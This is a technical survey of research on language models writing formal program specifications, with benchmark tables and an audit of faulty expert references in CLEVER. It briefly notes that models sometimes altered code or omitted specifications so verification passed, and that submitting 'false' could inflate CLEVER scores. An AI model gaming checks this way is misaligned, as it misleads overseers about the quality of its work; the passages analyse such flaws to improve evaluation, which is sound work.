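In Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, a model has to prove every test case. Their evaluation, COINS, uses the 164 HumanEval problems and specifications in Rocq. The model that writes a specification sees the problem's description and a correct Python solution, so this is not a test of deriving specifications from documentation alone. Each specification then goes through four stages:

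1. Rocq must be able to compile it.
2. A second model, the prover, must prove that it accepts the first correct input-output pair.
3. The prover must do the same for all the correct pairs, on average 756 per problem.
4. The prover looks at ten incorrect outputs and tries to prove that the specification accepts any it thinks would pass. One such proof disqualifies the specification.

The prover gets three attempts at each proof and receives Rocq's error messages between attempts. In the main comparison, the prover was always Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the six models at proving. The table gives the number of specifications that passed each stage. Its last row gives the same prover's results on specifications that formal-methods researchers wrote and reviewed by hand.

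| Specifications by | Compiled | First pair | All correct pairs | Incorrect outputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 | 46 | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 | 25 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 74 | 24 | 24 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 | 7 | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 | 3 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1% |
| Experts | not reported | 124 | 50 | 50 | 30% |

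Gemini's 28% is close to the experts' 30%. The experts know Rocq well and wrote their specifications carefully, yet 70% of those specifications failed, so even a perfect model would probably have scored far below 100%. Yang and colleagues pooled the results of all six models and found 59 problems on which at least one model succeeded, compared with 50 for the experts. They take this as a sign that the best models produce specifications at a rate approaching that of experts. The similar totals could equally mean that the prover reaches its limit at about the same point whoever wrote the specification.

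The drop between the first pair and all the pairs supports the second reading. Of the specifications that passed the first pair, 46% of Gemini's and 40% of the experts' also passed the rest. If the drop came mainly from mistakes in the specifications, the experts' should have done better than Gemini's. The number of proofs alone could explain much of the drop. If a prover succeeded on 99.8% of true statements and its failures were independent, it would prove all of a set of 756 only 22% of the time.

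The score for the same specifications also depends on the prover. GPT-5's specifications passed all correct pairs on 12 problems when GPT-5 did the proving and on 25 when Gemini did. In an experiment where each model initially proved its own specifications, switching to Gemini as the prover added 3 percentage points on average, and switching to the experts' specifications added 5.

Proofs also failed for reasons that had little to do with what the specifications meant. Rocq sometimes proved the easy parts of a goal automatically, and the model's script then applied the proof of an easy part to the hard part that remained. Models tried to prove facts about permutations from scratch when a library already contained them. Some large numbers crashed Rocq because one of its number types represents 1,000 as a thousand applications of "plus one".

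The table still puts bounds on the share of Gemini's specifications that compile and accept every correct pair. The share is at least 28%, because Rocq checked the proofs for those specifications, and at most 78%, because the other 22% did not compile.

Compilation errors are easy to see. The three best models wrote 156 specifications that did not compile. Of these, 45% mixed up types, most often Rocq's two kinds of whole number, 22% lacked an import, and 17% used a form of recursion that Rocq could not recognize as terminating. Errors in meaning can be much harder to spot. For example, one problem asks for the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude Opus 4.5's specification required every position at which the answer occurs to come no later than any position of a longest string. In the list ["a","a"], the answer "a" occurs at positions 0 and 1, so the specification compiles but rejects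 the right answer because it requires 1 to be at most 0.

The last stage disqualified no specifications. Yang and colleagues conclude that, at least for simple programs, a specification that accepts hundreds of correct pairs is usually precise as well. But a weak specification survives this stage whenever the prover misjudges an output or fails to find the proof. Such failures are still possible, though less likely because the prover has already handled hundreds of similar cases for the same specification.

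The CLEVER benchmark also requires models to prove that their specifications are equivalent to an expert's. Success rates are under 1%, too low to tell the models apart, so adding this proof requirement would not help.

### Proving acceptance or rejection

A failed proof is less of a problem if the prover also attempts the opposite statement. For each case, Spec-Harness, the JML tool by Misu and colleagues, has the verifier try to prove in one task that the specification accepts the output and in another that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds within 300 seconds, the case is undecided and does not count for or against the specification.

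They use the method to examine specifications that a verifier has already approved. In one example, a model specified the Java function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters:

```java
requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z') ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');
```

The verifier proves that the code satisfies the specification. But for the input "b", the specification accepts any capital letter, including "Q", and for "B" it accepts any output. The precondition also excludes characters such as "+", which the function is supposed to return unchanged, so a program could do anything with those too.

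Such weak specifications were common. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications that had passed verification. Language models wrote nearly all of them, and two older tools wrote the rest. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition. In over half of those cases, the model had returned the program without any specification, which still passes verification. In another 5.6% of the total, the model had changed the code, so the proof applied to a different program.

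Only 35.6% of the verified specifications met the 75% standard for adequacy on both correct and altered outputs. Houdini had the highest verification rate. It predates language models and works by filling in templates and deleting whatever the verifier disproves. It produced a verified specification for 94% of the tasks in one benchmark, but only 2% of the tasks got one that met the adequacy standard. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so Houdini accumulated preconditions until they contradicted one another. In 91% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so the proof applied to no inputs.

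The models in this study worked from Java code without docstrings, stripped of names that hinted at its purpose, so the percentages don't estimate how often specifications derived from documentation are weak. They do show that a verification rate is a poor measure of a specification's quality, whatever its source.

The scores can also guide a model while it writes. Misu and colleagues let coding agents call Spec-Harness during the task and then judged the results on tests the agents had not seen. With OpenAI's Codex, the share of tasks with an adequate verified specification rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a harder one. Anthropic's Claude Code improved less, from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%, and it got fewer specifications verified overall. Stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and the agents had only ten tool calls per task.

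### Test assertions inside a Dafny program

Dafny offers a simpler way to notice a weak specification, because it verifies a test as it would any other caller, using only the function's specification. An assertion in the test therefore fails to verify if the postcondition is too weak to imply the expected result, even if the code returns that result.

In Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, models received 110 Dafny programs with comments, working code and tests of this kind, and had to add everything needed for a proof. One program searches an array for a value and, according to its comment, returns "an index where x occurs, or -1 if not found". Claude Opus 4.5 produced three different specifications for it in separate attempts, and the code verified against all of them:

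- The weakest version said that a result of −1 means the value is absent and that a result of 0 or more is a position of the value. It said nothing about −2 or −5. The tests failed, because Dafny could not conclude that a search for 2 in [3,2,1,3] returns 1.
- A correct version added that the result is at least −1 and smaller than the array's length, and all the tests passed.
- The strictest version also required the first position at which the value occurs. The code does return the first position, but the comment allows any, so this specification is wrong. The ordinary tests all passed.

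To catch the strictest version of the specification, Faria and colleagues use assertions that should fail. The value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3 of the test array, so Dafny should not be able to prove from a correct specification that the search returns 0. If it can, the specification is too strict.

They examined 165 of Claude's failed attempts, excluding syntax errors and timeouts. In 7 of them, the code verified and only the test assertions revealed a weak or missing postcondition. Most failures had other causes, so the tests were rarely the only check that stopped a weak specification from verifying. But the models could see the tests as they wrote, which probably prevented some weak specifications.

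Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together found annotations that passed both the proof and the tests for 108 of the 110 programs, usually within two attempts. The researchers compared the final preconditions and postconditions for all 110 programs with the manual ones and judged 106 (96%) logically equivalent. The other four followed the code where it differed from the comment. In three, the precondition omitted a restriction that the comment states but the code does not need, such as that an array must be non-empty. The fourth was the search specification that required the first position. When the researchers added assertions that should fail, Claude corrected all four.

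The 96% is much higher than the other figures in this section, but the models had working code, a comment, tests and repeated feedback from the verifier. A developer who wants to check new code against its docstring may have only the docstring.

### A specification with an executable twin

AuXSpec, a system for Lean that Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, describe, avoids proving test cases one by one. It pairs each declarative postcondition, which states what must be true of the result, with an executable version that Lean can run. For the common-elements task, the declarative version says that any number is in the result if and only if it is in both arrays. An executable twin, written here in Python, would be:

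```python
all(x in a and x in b for x in result) and all(x in result for x in a if x in b)
```

The runnable version of the specification checks only the numbers in the arrays and the result. No other number can break the rule, so this version always agrees with the original. One proof of that agreement covers every possible test, so individual tests need no proofs of their own. Lean could produce the runnable version automatically for about a third of the problems in the dataset, and a model had to write it for the rest.

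Because the tests took few resources to run, it was practical to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from a score for each. An attempt scores 0.1 if it doesn't compile, 0.2 if it fails a test, and 1 if it passes all the tests and satisfies several language-model judges. A specification that only restates an algorithm also scores 0.1, to discourage the model from copying a solution into it.

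Wang and colleagues trained two open Qwen models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, on worked examples and then trained them this way. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of four attempts. AuXSpec-Test is a set of 300 LeetCode problems they held back from training. On VERINA, the prompt contained no test cases.

| Model | AuXSpec-Test: one attempt | Four attempts | VERINA: one attempt | Four attempts |
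|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuXSpec, 27 billion | 65.7% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| AuXSpec, 9 billion | 58.6% | 82.7% | 73.7% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 81.3% | 77.8% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8% | 83.7% | 69.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 59.7% | 42.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 4.5% | 14.3% | 7.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

The trained models matched or beat much larger ones. Their lead on AuXSpec-Test may come partly from training on its unusual format, which the general models had to learn from the prompt. The larger AuXSpec model also led on VERINA, which is a fairer comparison because it has its own format and scores specifications against its own references.

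Including test cases in the prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on VERINA in one attempt from 42.1% to 85.1%, and Claude Opus 5's from 77.8% to 86.2%. A few sample inputs and outputs in the docstring may help a programmer more than a better model would.

The tests run only on the executable twin, so their results apply to the declarative version only once someone has proved that the two agree. Wang and colleagues did not require this proof during training or scoring. They attempted it afterward and succeeded for 99.2% of the two trained models' accepted outputs. This percentage excludes specifications that failed the tests or that the judges rejected.

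The twin specifications can agree with each other without matching the description. An expert reviewed the 300 problems of AuXSpec-Test, whose original specifications came from the same kind of automatic process, and found 9 in which both versions shared a misunderstanding. In a separate review of 100 accepted outputs from the trained models, the experts confirmed 90. All ten errors were in the part that defines which inputs are valid. If 90% of accepted outputs are correct across the whole benchmark, the larger model's one-attempt score of 65.7% would fall to about 59%.

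## Derived specifications compared with experts' own

VERINA's evaluation uses tests when it finds no proof that a derived specification agrees with the expert's reference. The CLEVER benchmark is stricter, requiring a model to write its specification without seeing the reference and then prove that the two are logically equivalent. But if the reference is wrong, such a proof doesn't show that the model's specification is right, and about half of CLEVER's references turned out to be faulty.

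### CLEVER's four stages

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, adapted 161 of HumanEval's 164 problems to Lean. They wrote a reference specification for each by hand, which took 25 minutes on average, and spent another 15 minutes per problem reviewing one another's work. A model has to get through four stages:

1. It reads the docstring and writes a specification in Lean.
2. It proves that this specification is equivalent to the reference.
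3. It writes a program for the task.
4. It proves that the program satisfies the reference.

A specification in CLEVER is a statement about a program f and an input x. If P is the reference and Q the derived specification, the second stage asks for a proof of this:

for every program f: (P(f, x) for every x) if and only if (Q(f, x) for every x)

Exactly the same programs must satisfy both the derived specification and the reference. Thakur and colleagues phrased the references in roundabout ways so that a model could not copy a program out of them. For adding two numbers, the reference requires the result minus x minus y to be zero, whereas a model would naturally write that the result is x + y.

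In 2025, with ten minutes per problem, the best system on the first two stages completed them for 3 problems, and the best system on the last two completed them for 14. The only problem for which any system completed all four stages was the addition of two numbers.

A failed proof doesn't establish that two specifications differ. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed automatic proof search on specifications that GPT-5.6 Sol had written for CLEVER. The search proved no equivalences, not even for addition, where one line of algebra is enough. Someone has to examine each failure to learn why it occurred.

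### The audit

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, did this for all 161 problems. They ran three AI agents: Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's agent software, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in the OpenHands framework. Each agent could run Lean, read its error messages and search its mathematical library. Claude and GPT-5.4 had an hour per attempt, and Kimi, which ran more slowly on a local cluster, had four.

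The auditors tried three prompts. The simple prompt contained the docstring without its examples. The guided prompt added examples, test cases and advice on matters such as unusual inputs. Claude had drafted this advice from the records of its first run, and the auditors then removed anything specific to the benchmark. They gave the third prompt only to Claude, for the 105 problems where the specification it wrote from the guided prompt had not been proved equivalent. They asked for every defensible reading of the docstring, and Claude wrote up to four specifications per problem.

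An agent that could not prove equivalence had to report that it had simply failed, that one of the specifications contradicted the docstring or the tests, or that the two specifications were different but defensible readings. It had to support either of the last two reports with an argument or a counterexample. When an agent reported an error, Claude determined in a further analysis whether the error was in the reference, the derived specification or both. The auditors then merged Claude's runs into one verdict per problem and inspected the arguments by hand.

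| Verdict | Problems |
|---|---|
| The reference is faulty | 80 |
| A definition that the reference relies on is faulty | 1 |
| The reference is sound and Claude proved equivalence | 65 |
| The reference is sound but Claude's specifications follow another defensible reading | 13 |
| Claude produced no valid specification | 2 |

The merging rule was biased toward finding the reference at fault, because a report from one run was enough. But Claude reported the same fault in at least two runs for 73 of the 81 problems in the first two rows. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose reports did not count toward the verdicts, between them found the reference at fault on 77 of those 81 problems and on only 8 of the other 80. The auditors also sent every finding to CLEVER's developers, who accepted them all and are correcting the benchmark. Memorization of the published references is unlikely to explain these results,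 because a model that had memorized them would tend to repeat their faults.

Others had already found some of the problems. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kafle and colleagues (2026) ran property-based tests on the references and found 18 faulty ones in CLEVER. With the help of an automatic prover, they also found 16 among VERINA's 189. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) corrected several of CLEVER's specifications while translating them into another notation. The audit's count is much higher, probably because a random test reveals a fault only if it happens to use an input that exposes it, whereas an agent trying to prove equivalence has to account for every difference.

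### Valid in 98.8% of cases, equivalent in 41.6%

The auditors called a derived specification *valid* if the agent that compared it with the reference judged it a defensible reading of the docstring. They called it *accepted* if the agent proved it equivalent to the reference, which is CLEVER's own criterion. The table counts a problem for a system if any of that system's runs succeeded on it.

| System | Valid, all 161 problems | Accepted, all 161 | Valid, 80 sound references | Accepted, 80 sound references |
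|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 41.6% | 97.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 37.3% | 91.3% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 28.6% | 78.8% | 55.0% |

The reference is faulty in 79 of the 92 problems that make up Claude's gap, and in the other 13 Claude's specifications follow a different reading. Weak proving skills explain little of the gap, since only 4 of Claude's 102 failures in the first run were unfinished proofs. The guided prompt cut the number of problems with errors in Claude's own specifications from 10 to 2, but the number of specifications accepted under CLEVER's measure fell from 59 to 56.

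The 41.6% deserves more trust than the 98.8%, though, because Lean checked every proof behind it. The 98.8% rests on the agents' judgment, and the judge was a fresh instance of the same model that had written the specification, so it could easily share a misreading. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's results and found its arguments reliable, but the CLEVER team confirmed only the verdicts on the benchmark, not the validity of the derived specifications. When Claude later tried to prove programs correct against its own specifications, it found some errors that the comparison had missed. The 98.8% also counts the best of up to six specifications per problem. With the guided prompt alone, 97.5% were valid and 34.8% accepted.

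Claude completed all four of CLEVER's stages on 59 problems, compared with one in 2025, though with a newer model, more time and better tools.

### The area of a triangle

One of the 80 faulty references belongs to a function with the docstring "Given length of a side and high return area for a triangle", where "high" means height. Nair and colleagues print the reference. Its core, for a side a and height h, is:

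```
a = 0 → result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 * result / a = h)
```

The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". Its writers evidently had two rules in mind: a side of length 0 gives an area of 0, and any other side gives the usual formula. But Lean groups ∧ more tightly than the arrow, so everything after the first arrow applies only when a is 0. For any other side, the reference requires nothing. The repair is a pair of brackets:

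```
(a = 0 → result = 0) ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 * result / a = h)
```

GPT-5.6 Sol's specification for the same docstring says that if a and h are not negative, the result is a × h / 2. For a side of 2 and a height of 3, the area is 3, and the three versions compare as follows:

| Result | Reference as written | Reference with brackets | Derived specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
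| 0 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 999 | accepts | rejects | rejects |

A function that always returned 0 would satisfy the reference as written. The derived specification is clearly better, but CLEVER has to reject it because no one can prove it equivalent to a reference that allows 999.

Adding the brackets would still not make the two specifications equivalent. The repaired reference also covers negative sides, so for a = −2 and h = 3 it requires an area of −3, while the derived specification allows any result. The docstring doesn't mention negative lengths, since no triangle has one. Correcting the expert's mistake would change this problem from an error to a difference of interpretation, but the derived specification would still fail.

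### How experts' specifications go wrong

Sosso and colleagues sorted the errors into twelve kinds. Five references contain two kinds, so the numbers add up to 85.

| Error | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | describes decrypting a text when the docstring asks for encrypting it |
| Condition on the input written as a requirement | 15 | requires a modulus to be positive instead of assuming it, so a modulus of 0 makes every result wrong |
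| Missing brackets | 12 | the triangle |
| Missing requirement | 8 | lets a program drop repeated values |
| Rule applied to inputs that cannot satisfy it | 7 | expects text in a certain format and has no provision for other text |
| Seven rarer kinds | 22 | treats the missing first letter of an empty text as the vowel A |

Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contain a mistake in using Lean. The experts probably understood most of these tasks but wrote something slightly different from what they meant. Claude's errors, by contrast, were nearly all missing or misstated requirements, and only two came from misusing Lean. So an expert reviewing a model's specification needs to watch for different mistakes than an expert writing one from scratch.

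The faults also vary greatly in seriousness, but the figure of 80 counts them all the same way. A reference that fails only for a modulus of 0 would rarely matter in practice, while one that confuses encryption with decryption is useless.

A faulty reference often doesn't prevent a successful proof. Claude wrote programs and proved them correct against 104 of the references, 34 of which were faulty. All of these proofs passed Lean's check, but about a third of them show that a program meets a mistaken specification. The agents could see the reference when they wrote the program, so they could fit the program to it. Trying to prove code correct exposed only about half of the faulty references, and comparing two independently written specifications exposed most of the rest.

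### Specifications that nothing can satisfy

Some of the errors make a reference specification impossible to satisfy, and CLEVER's definition of equivalence then gives a strange result. Suppose one specification for a function of x and y requires result × y = x, which describes division, and another requires result × y = 2x, which describes twice the quotient. For x = 6 and y = 3, the first requires a result of 2 and the second requires 4.

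Neither specification excludes y = 0. For x = 1 and y = 0, the first requires 0 = 1 and the second requires 0 = 2, so no result satisfies either. No program can therefore satisfy either specification on every input. Both sides of the "if and only if" in CLEVER's statement are false for every program, which makes the statement true, so the two specifications count as equivalent.

Claude proved such an equivalence twice in the audit, once for the problem that expects text in a certain format and once for a problem in which a faulty definition made division by zero impossible to handle. These two cases are why 67 of Claude's specifications were accepted but only 65 match a sound reference.

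The effect on the score was small, but a model that exploited the flaw could raise its score much more. Judging by the auditors' summaries, at least a dozen of the faulty references have an input for which no result is acceptable. Each of these is equivalent to the specification `false`, which rejects everything. A model that submitted `false` for those problems would solve at least four times as many as the best system did at this stage in 2025. This would not raise CLEVER's end-to-end score, which also requires a program that satisfies the reference.

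Sosso and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to compare the specifications input by input, which would separate the two examples above at x = 6 and y = 3. But this could reject some good pairs. For instance, the *CLEVER* reference for the sum and product of a list defines the result through the function's own result on a shorter list, so it can disagree with a direct definition on one input even though the same programs satisfy both overall. The second remedy is to require, for each specification, a program that provably satisfies it, which rules out impossible specifications directly.

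### Docstrings with more than one right reading

Correcting all 80 references would still leave the 13 problems where both specifications are defensible. One of them asks whether a list is monotonic. In a Swift version of the problem by the software company MacPaw, the description reads "Return true is array elements are monotonically increasing or decreasing", with "is" for "if". It comes with three examples, the first three rows of this table:

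| Input | Every element must differ from the one before | Equal neighbors are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| [1,2,4,20] | true | true |
| [1,20,4,10] | false | false |
| [4,1,0,−10] | true | true |
| [4,1,1,0] | false | true |

Mathematicians use "increasing" in both senses, and the examples fit both. Only the last input distinguishes them. MacPaw's tests include it with "true" as the expected result, so whoever wrote the tests allowed equal neighbors, but a model given only the description cannot infer this. Of the three agents, Claude treated the two specifications as different readings, while GPT-5.4 and Kimi reported the reference as faulty.

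Most of the disagreements were less visible because they concerned inputs that the docstring's author may never have considered. The first problem in CLEVER is to decide whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. For a list with a single number, the reference accepts either answer, while Claude's specification requires "false" because there are no two numbers to compare. Of the 142 differences the auditors classified, 73 concerned the limits of the permitted input and 37 concerned the form of the output, such as whether a filtered list must keep its original order. Both versions are consistent with the docstring's wording, as with "remove duplicates".

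Sometimes no implementation can satisfy the more literal reading of a docstring. Another of the 13 problems asks for a point at which a polynomial equals zero. Every specification the agents derived required an exact solution, as the docstring does. But CLEVER's version of the function must return a fraction, and x³ + 2 is not zero at any fraction. The reference instead accepts any result that brings the polynomial to within a millionth of zero, a tolerance that is not in the docstring.

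Writing more specifications produced few additional matches with the experts' own. Claude tried to cover every defensible reading of the 105 remaining problems and wrote 290 specifications, but only 15 of them, on 11 problems, proved equivalent to the reference. On the sound references, the number of accepted problems rose from 61 to 65. An unclear docstring can leave several choices open at once, and a specification has to match the expert's on all of them to be equivalent.

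If a docstring's author never made a choice or didn't record it, the text alone cannot determine which formal version is right. A score based on a single reference then partly measures how well the model guesses an expert's preferences. Sosso and colleagues recommend settling such choices before scoring, either by writing more precise descriptions or by having a model point out the possible readings until only one remains.

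## Checking docstring, specification and code against one another

A reference specification takes an expert's time and, as the audit of CLEVER found, may be wrong. A newly written function usually has neither a reference specification nor a trusted program to compare it with. It has a docstring and code, and a model can supply a specification, so a machine can then check whether the three agree.

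*Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) describes a checker that accepts a function only if its docstring, specification and code are all consistent with one another. A verifier can compare code with a specification, but no tool can directly compare either of them with ordinary language. Clover therefore relies on *reconstruction tests*. A language model reads one of the three and writes another from it without seeing the existing version, and Clover checks whether the two versions match. If a model reads only the docstring and writes a specification equivalent to the existing one, the docstring and the existing specification probably have the same content.

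### Six checks

Clover works on Dafny programs, and GPT-4 did all the rewriting in the main experiments. One of Clover's six checks is a proof, and the other five are reconstruction tests.

| Check | GPT-4 reads | GPT-4 writes | How Clover compares the new version with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | nothing | nothing | Dafny tries to prove that the code meets the specification |
| Specification to code | specification | code | it runs both programs on five test inputs |
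| Docstring to code | docstring | code | it runs both programs on five test inputs |
| Docstring to specification | docstring | specification | Dafny tries to prove the two equivalent |
| Specification to docstring | specification | docstring | GPT-4 judges whether the texts describe the same behavior |
| Code to docstring | code | docstring | GPT-4 judges whether the texts describe the same behavior |

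A function has to pass all six checks. If GPT-4's code or specification does not compile, it gets the error message and tries again, up to three times. It generates three docstrings each time it writes them, and only one has to match. Loop invariants count as part of the code, so "specification" here means only the preconditions and postconditions.

The method needs a docstring and a specification that each determine exactly one output for every permitted input. Otherwise two correct reconstructions could differ, and Clover would reject a good function.

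Sun and colleagues illustrate the checks with a function that finds the largest element of an array. Its docstring is "Returns the maximum value m present in the array a", and its specification, in simplified notation, is:

```
requires:  a has at least one element
ensures:   for every k:  m >= a[k]
ensures:   for some k:   m == a[k]
```

The code sets m to the first element, goes through the others and replaces m whenever it finds a larger one.

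1. **Proof.** Dafny proves that the code meets the specification, using the invariant that m is the largest element seen so far.
2. **Specification to code.** GPT-4 sees the specification and a function named `foo`, because the real name would give the task away. It writes a slightly different loop, which starts at position 0 instead of 1. Both programs give the same results on [1,2,3,4,5], [−1,−2,−3,−4,−5], [0,0,0], [5,10] and [99].
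3. **Docstring to code.** GPT-4 writes a function from the one-sentence docstring, and Clover runs it on the same five arrays.
4. **Docstring to specification.** GPT-4 writes that the length is greater than 0, where the original has "at least 1", and turns `m >= a[k]` into `a[k] <= m`. Dafny proves that the two preconditions permit the same inputs and that the two postconditions accept the same results.
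5. **Specification to docstring.** GPT-4 writes that the method returns the maximum value, which is at least as large as every element and is itself an element. In a separate call, with no memory of the first, GPT-4 judges this text equivalent to the original.
6. **Code to docstring.** GPT-4 describes the code, and again judges the two texts in a separate call. Clover first inserts the precondition into the code as an assertion, since nothing else there tells the model that the array must not be empty.

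The comparisons differ in strictness. Dafny accepts two specifications as equivalent only if they are, though it sometimes fails to prove a true equivalence, as it did for a function that tests whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. Testing on five inputs is much weaker. In all five arrays above, the largest element is either first or last, so a program that checked only the two ends would pass.

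### The argument for reconstruction

An appendix to the paper gives a mathematical argument for a single reconstruction test. Take the test that goes from a docstring x to a specification y. The argument makes these assumptions:

- **One meaning.** A docstring matches only one specification, apart from different ways of writing the same thing.
- **A preferred reading.** GPT-4's answers vary, but for each docstring one meaning is more likely than any other. Call it f(x).
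- **Alignment.** If x and y really match, y has the meaning f(x) with a probability c₁ close to 1. If they do not match, y has that meaning with a probability c₀ close to 0.
- **Concentration.** For a matching pair, GPT-4 produces its preferred reading with a probability of at least l, for example 30%. For a mismatched pair, no other reading has a probability above some negligible u. Each of these bounds holds with a probability of at least p, which is close to 1.
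- **Perfect comparison.** Clover always recognizes whether two specifications are equivalent.

From these it follows that:

chance of accepting a matching pair ≥ l · p · c₁

chance of accepting a mismatched pair ≤ c₀ + (1 − c₀)(p · u + 1 − p)

A mismatched pair can pass the check in three ways, which correspond to the terms of the second formula. The wrong specification may match GPT-4's preferred reading (c₀), or GPT-4 may produce the wrong specification by chance (u). The concentration bound may also fail (1 − p), in which case the pair is assumed to pass.

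Suppose that l is 0.3, u is 0.01, c₀ is 0.05, and c₁ and p are both 0.95. One attempt then accepts at least 27% of matching pairs and at most 11% of mismatched ones. If a pair gets ten attempts and needs to pass only one, the bounds rise to 88% and 18%. Repetition makes both kinds of pair more likely to be accepted, but it helps matching pairs much more.

The argument depends most on the assumption about c₀, because more attempts can't correct for it if it is wrong. If GPT-4 usually misreads a docstring in a certain way, and the specification contains the same misreading, GPT-4 will keep confirming it. Sun and colleagues expect this to be rare because models learn from human writing and so tend to interpret text as people do. That is plausible for a slip in a specification that a person wrote, but less so if GPT-4 derived the specification from the docstring, since the specification is then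 likely to match GPT-4's usual reading, whether or not that reading is right.

The argument also does not extend to all six checks together. If a bad function had a 10% chance of passing each of the five reconstruction tests, and the tests were independent, only one in 100,000 bad functions would pass all five, but one in ten would pass if a single misreading decided all the results. Sun and colleagues say they do not assume independence, and their results support that choice. Multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks predicts that 59% of correct programs would pass every check, but 75% did, because an easy program tends to pass them all.

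### Do models repeat one another's mistakes?

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice exams, where it is easy to tell whether two wrong answers match. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared the answers of 37 models on an exam of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models got 160 of the questions wrong. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did, though the answer key may be wrong for some of these questions.

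Using a different model for the reconstruction may help less than hoped. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so on more than 99%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so better models may not solve the problem.

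A vote among many models has the same problem. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These figures probably overstate the problem for specifications. An exam question has only a few wrong options, often including one designed to be tempting, while a specification can go wrong in many more ways. Two models are unlikely to make the same typing error in a formula. Misreadings are more like exam questions because an ambiguous phrase may have only a few plausible readings. "Remove duplicates" has two obvious ones, and a model that picks the wrong one will often do so again. The closest evidence in the research on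 specifications is the expert review of AuXSpec's test problems, which found that both versions of the specification shared a misunderstanding in 9 of 300 cases.

### Results on 60 textbook programs

To test Clover, Sun and colleagues wrote 60 short, textbook-style Dafny programs, each with a docstring and a specification, and checked them by hand. The table shows how many passed each check. "Ten attempts" means that Clover ran each check ten times and counted it as passed if any attempt succeeded.

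| Check | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 60 | 60 |
| Specification to code | 53 | 57 |
| Docstring to code | 49 | 56 |
| Docstring to specification | 51 | 53 |
| Specification to docstring | 60 | 60 |
| Code to docstring | 58 | 60 |
| **All six** | **45 (75%)** | **52 (87%)** |

With one attempt, Clover wrongly rejected 15 of the 60 correct Dafny programs, or a quarter. Most failures came from GPT-4's weak knowledge of Dafny's syntax. A version for the verifier Verus did about as well, accepting 32 of 41 correct programs with one attempt and 36 with ten. With the open model CodeLlama-34b in place of GPT-4, Clover accepted only 2 of the 60 Dafny programs.

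The researchers then made four faulty versions of each program, 240 in all. They chose errors that leave the code consistent with its specification, so Dafny verifies all of them and only the reconstruction tests can detect the errors. Each cell gives the number of rejections out of 60, with one attempt and with ten.

| Check | Docstring changed | Specification weakened | Specification and docstring weakened | Code and specification changed |
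|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification to code | 7, 3 | 26, 16 | 26, 21 | 33, 27 |
| Docstring to code | 39, 37 | 11, 4 | 31, 18 | 58, 55 |
| Docstring to specification | 57, 54 | 60, 60 | 44, 30 | 60, 60 |
| Specification to docstring | 42, 34 | 24, 13 | 24, 4 | 42, 27 |
| Code to docstring | 57, 54 | 0, 0 | 51, 43 | 43, 40 |
| **At least one check** | **60, 60** | **60, 60** | **60, 60** | **60, 60** |

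Clover accepted none of the 240, but some of the rejections in the table are failures of reconstruction rather than detections of a fault. When only the docstring is faulty, the specification and the code still match, yet the specification-to-code test rejected 7 programs with one attempt and 3 with ten. It rejected the same number of correct programs in each case.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when the researchers weakened the specification and the docstring together. They kept the two consistent with each other, but the docstring-to-specification test still rejected 44 of the 60 programs with one attempt and 30 with ten, probably because a vague docstring fits more than one specification and GPT-4 wrote a different one. Rejecting these programs was correct, but partly by accident. If the model reconstructed specifications from vague docstrings more faithfully, this test would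 reject fewer of these programs, and Clover would depend more on the tests that involve the code.

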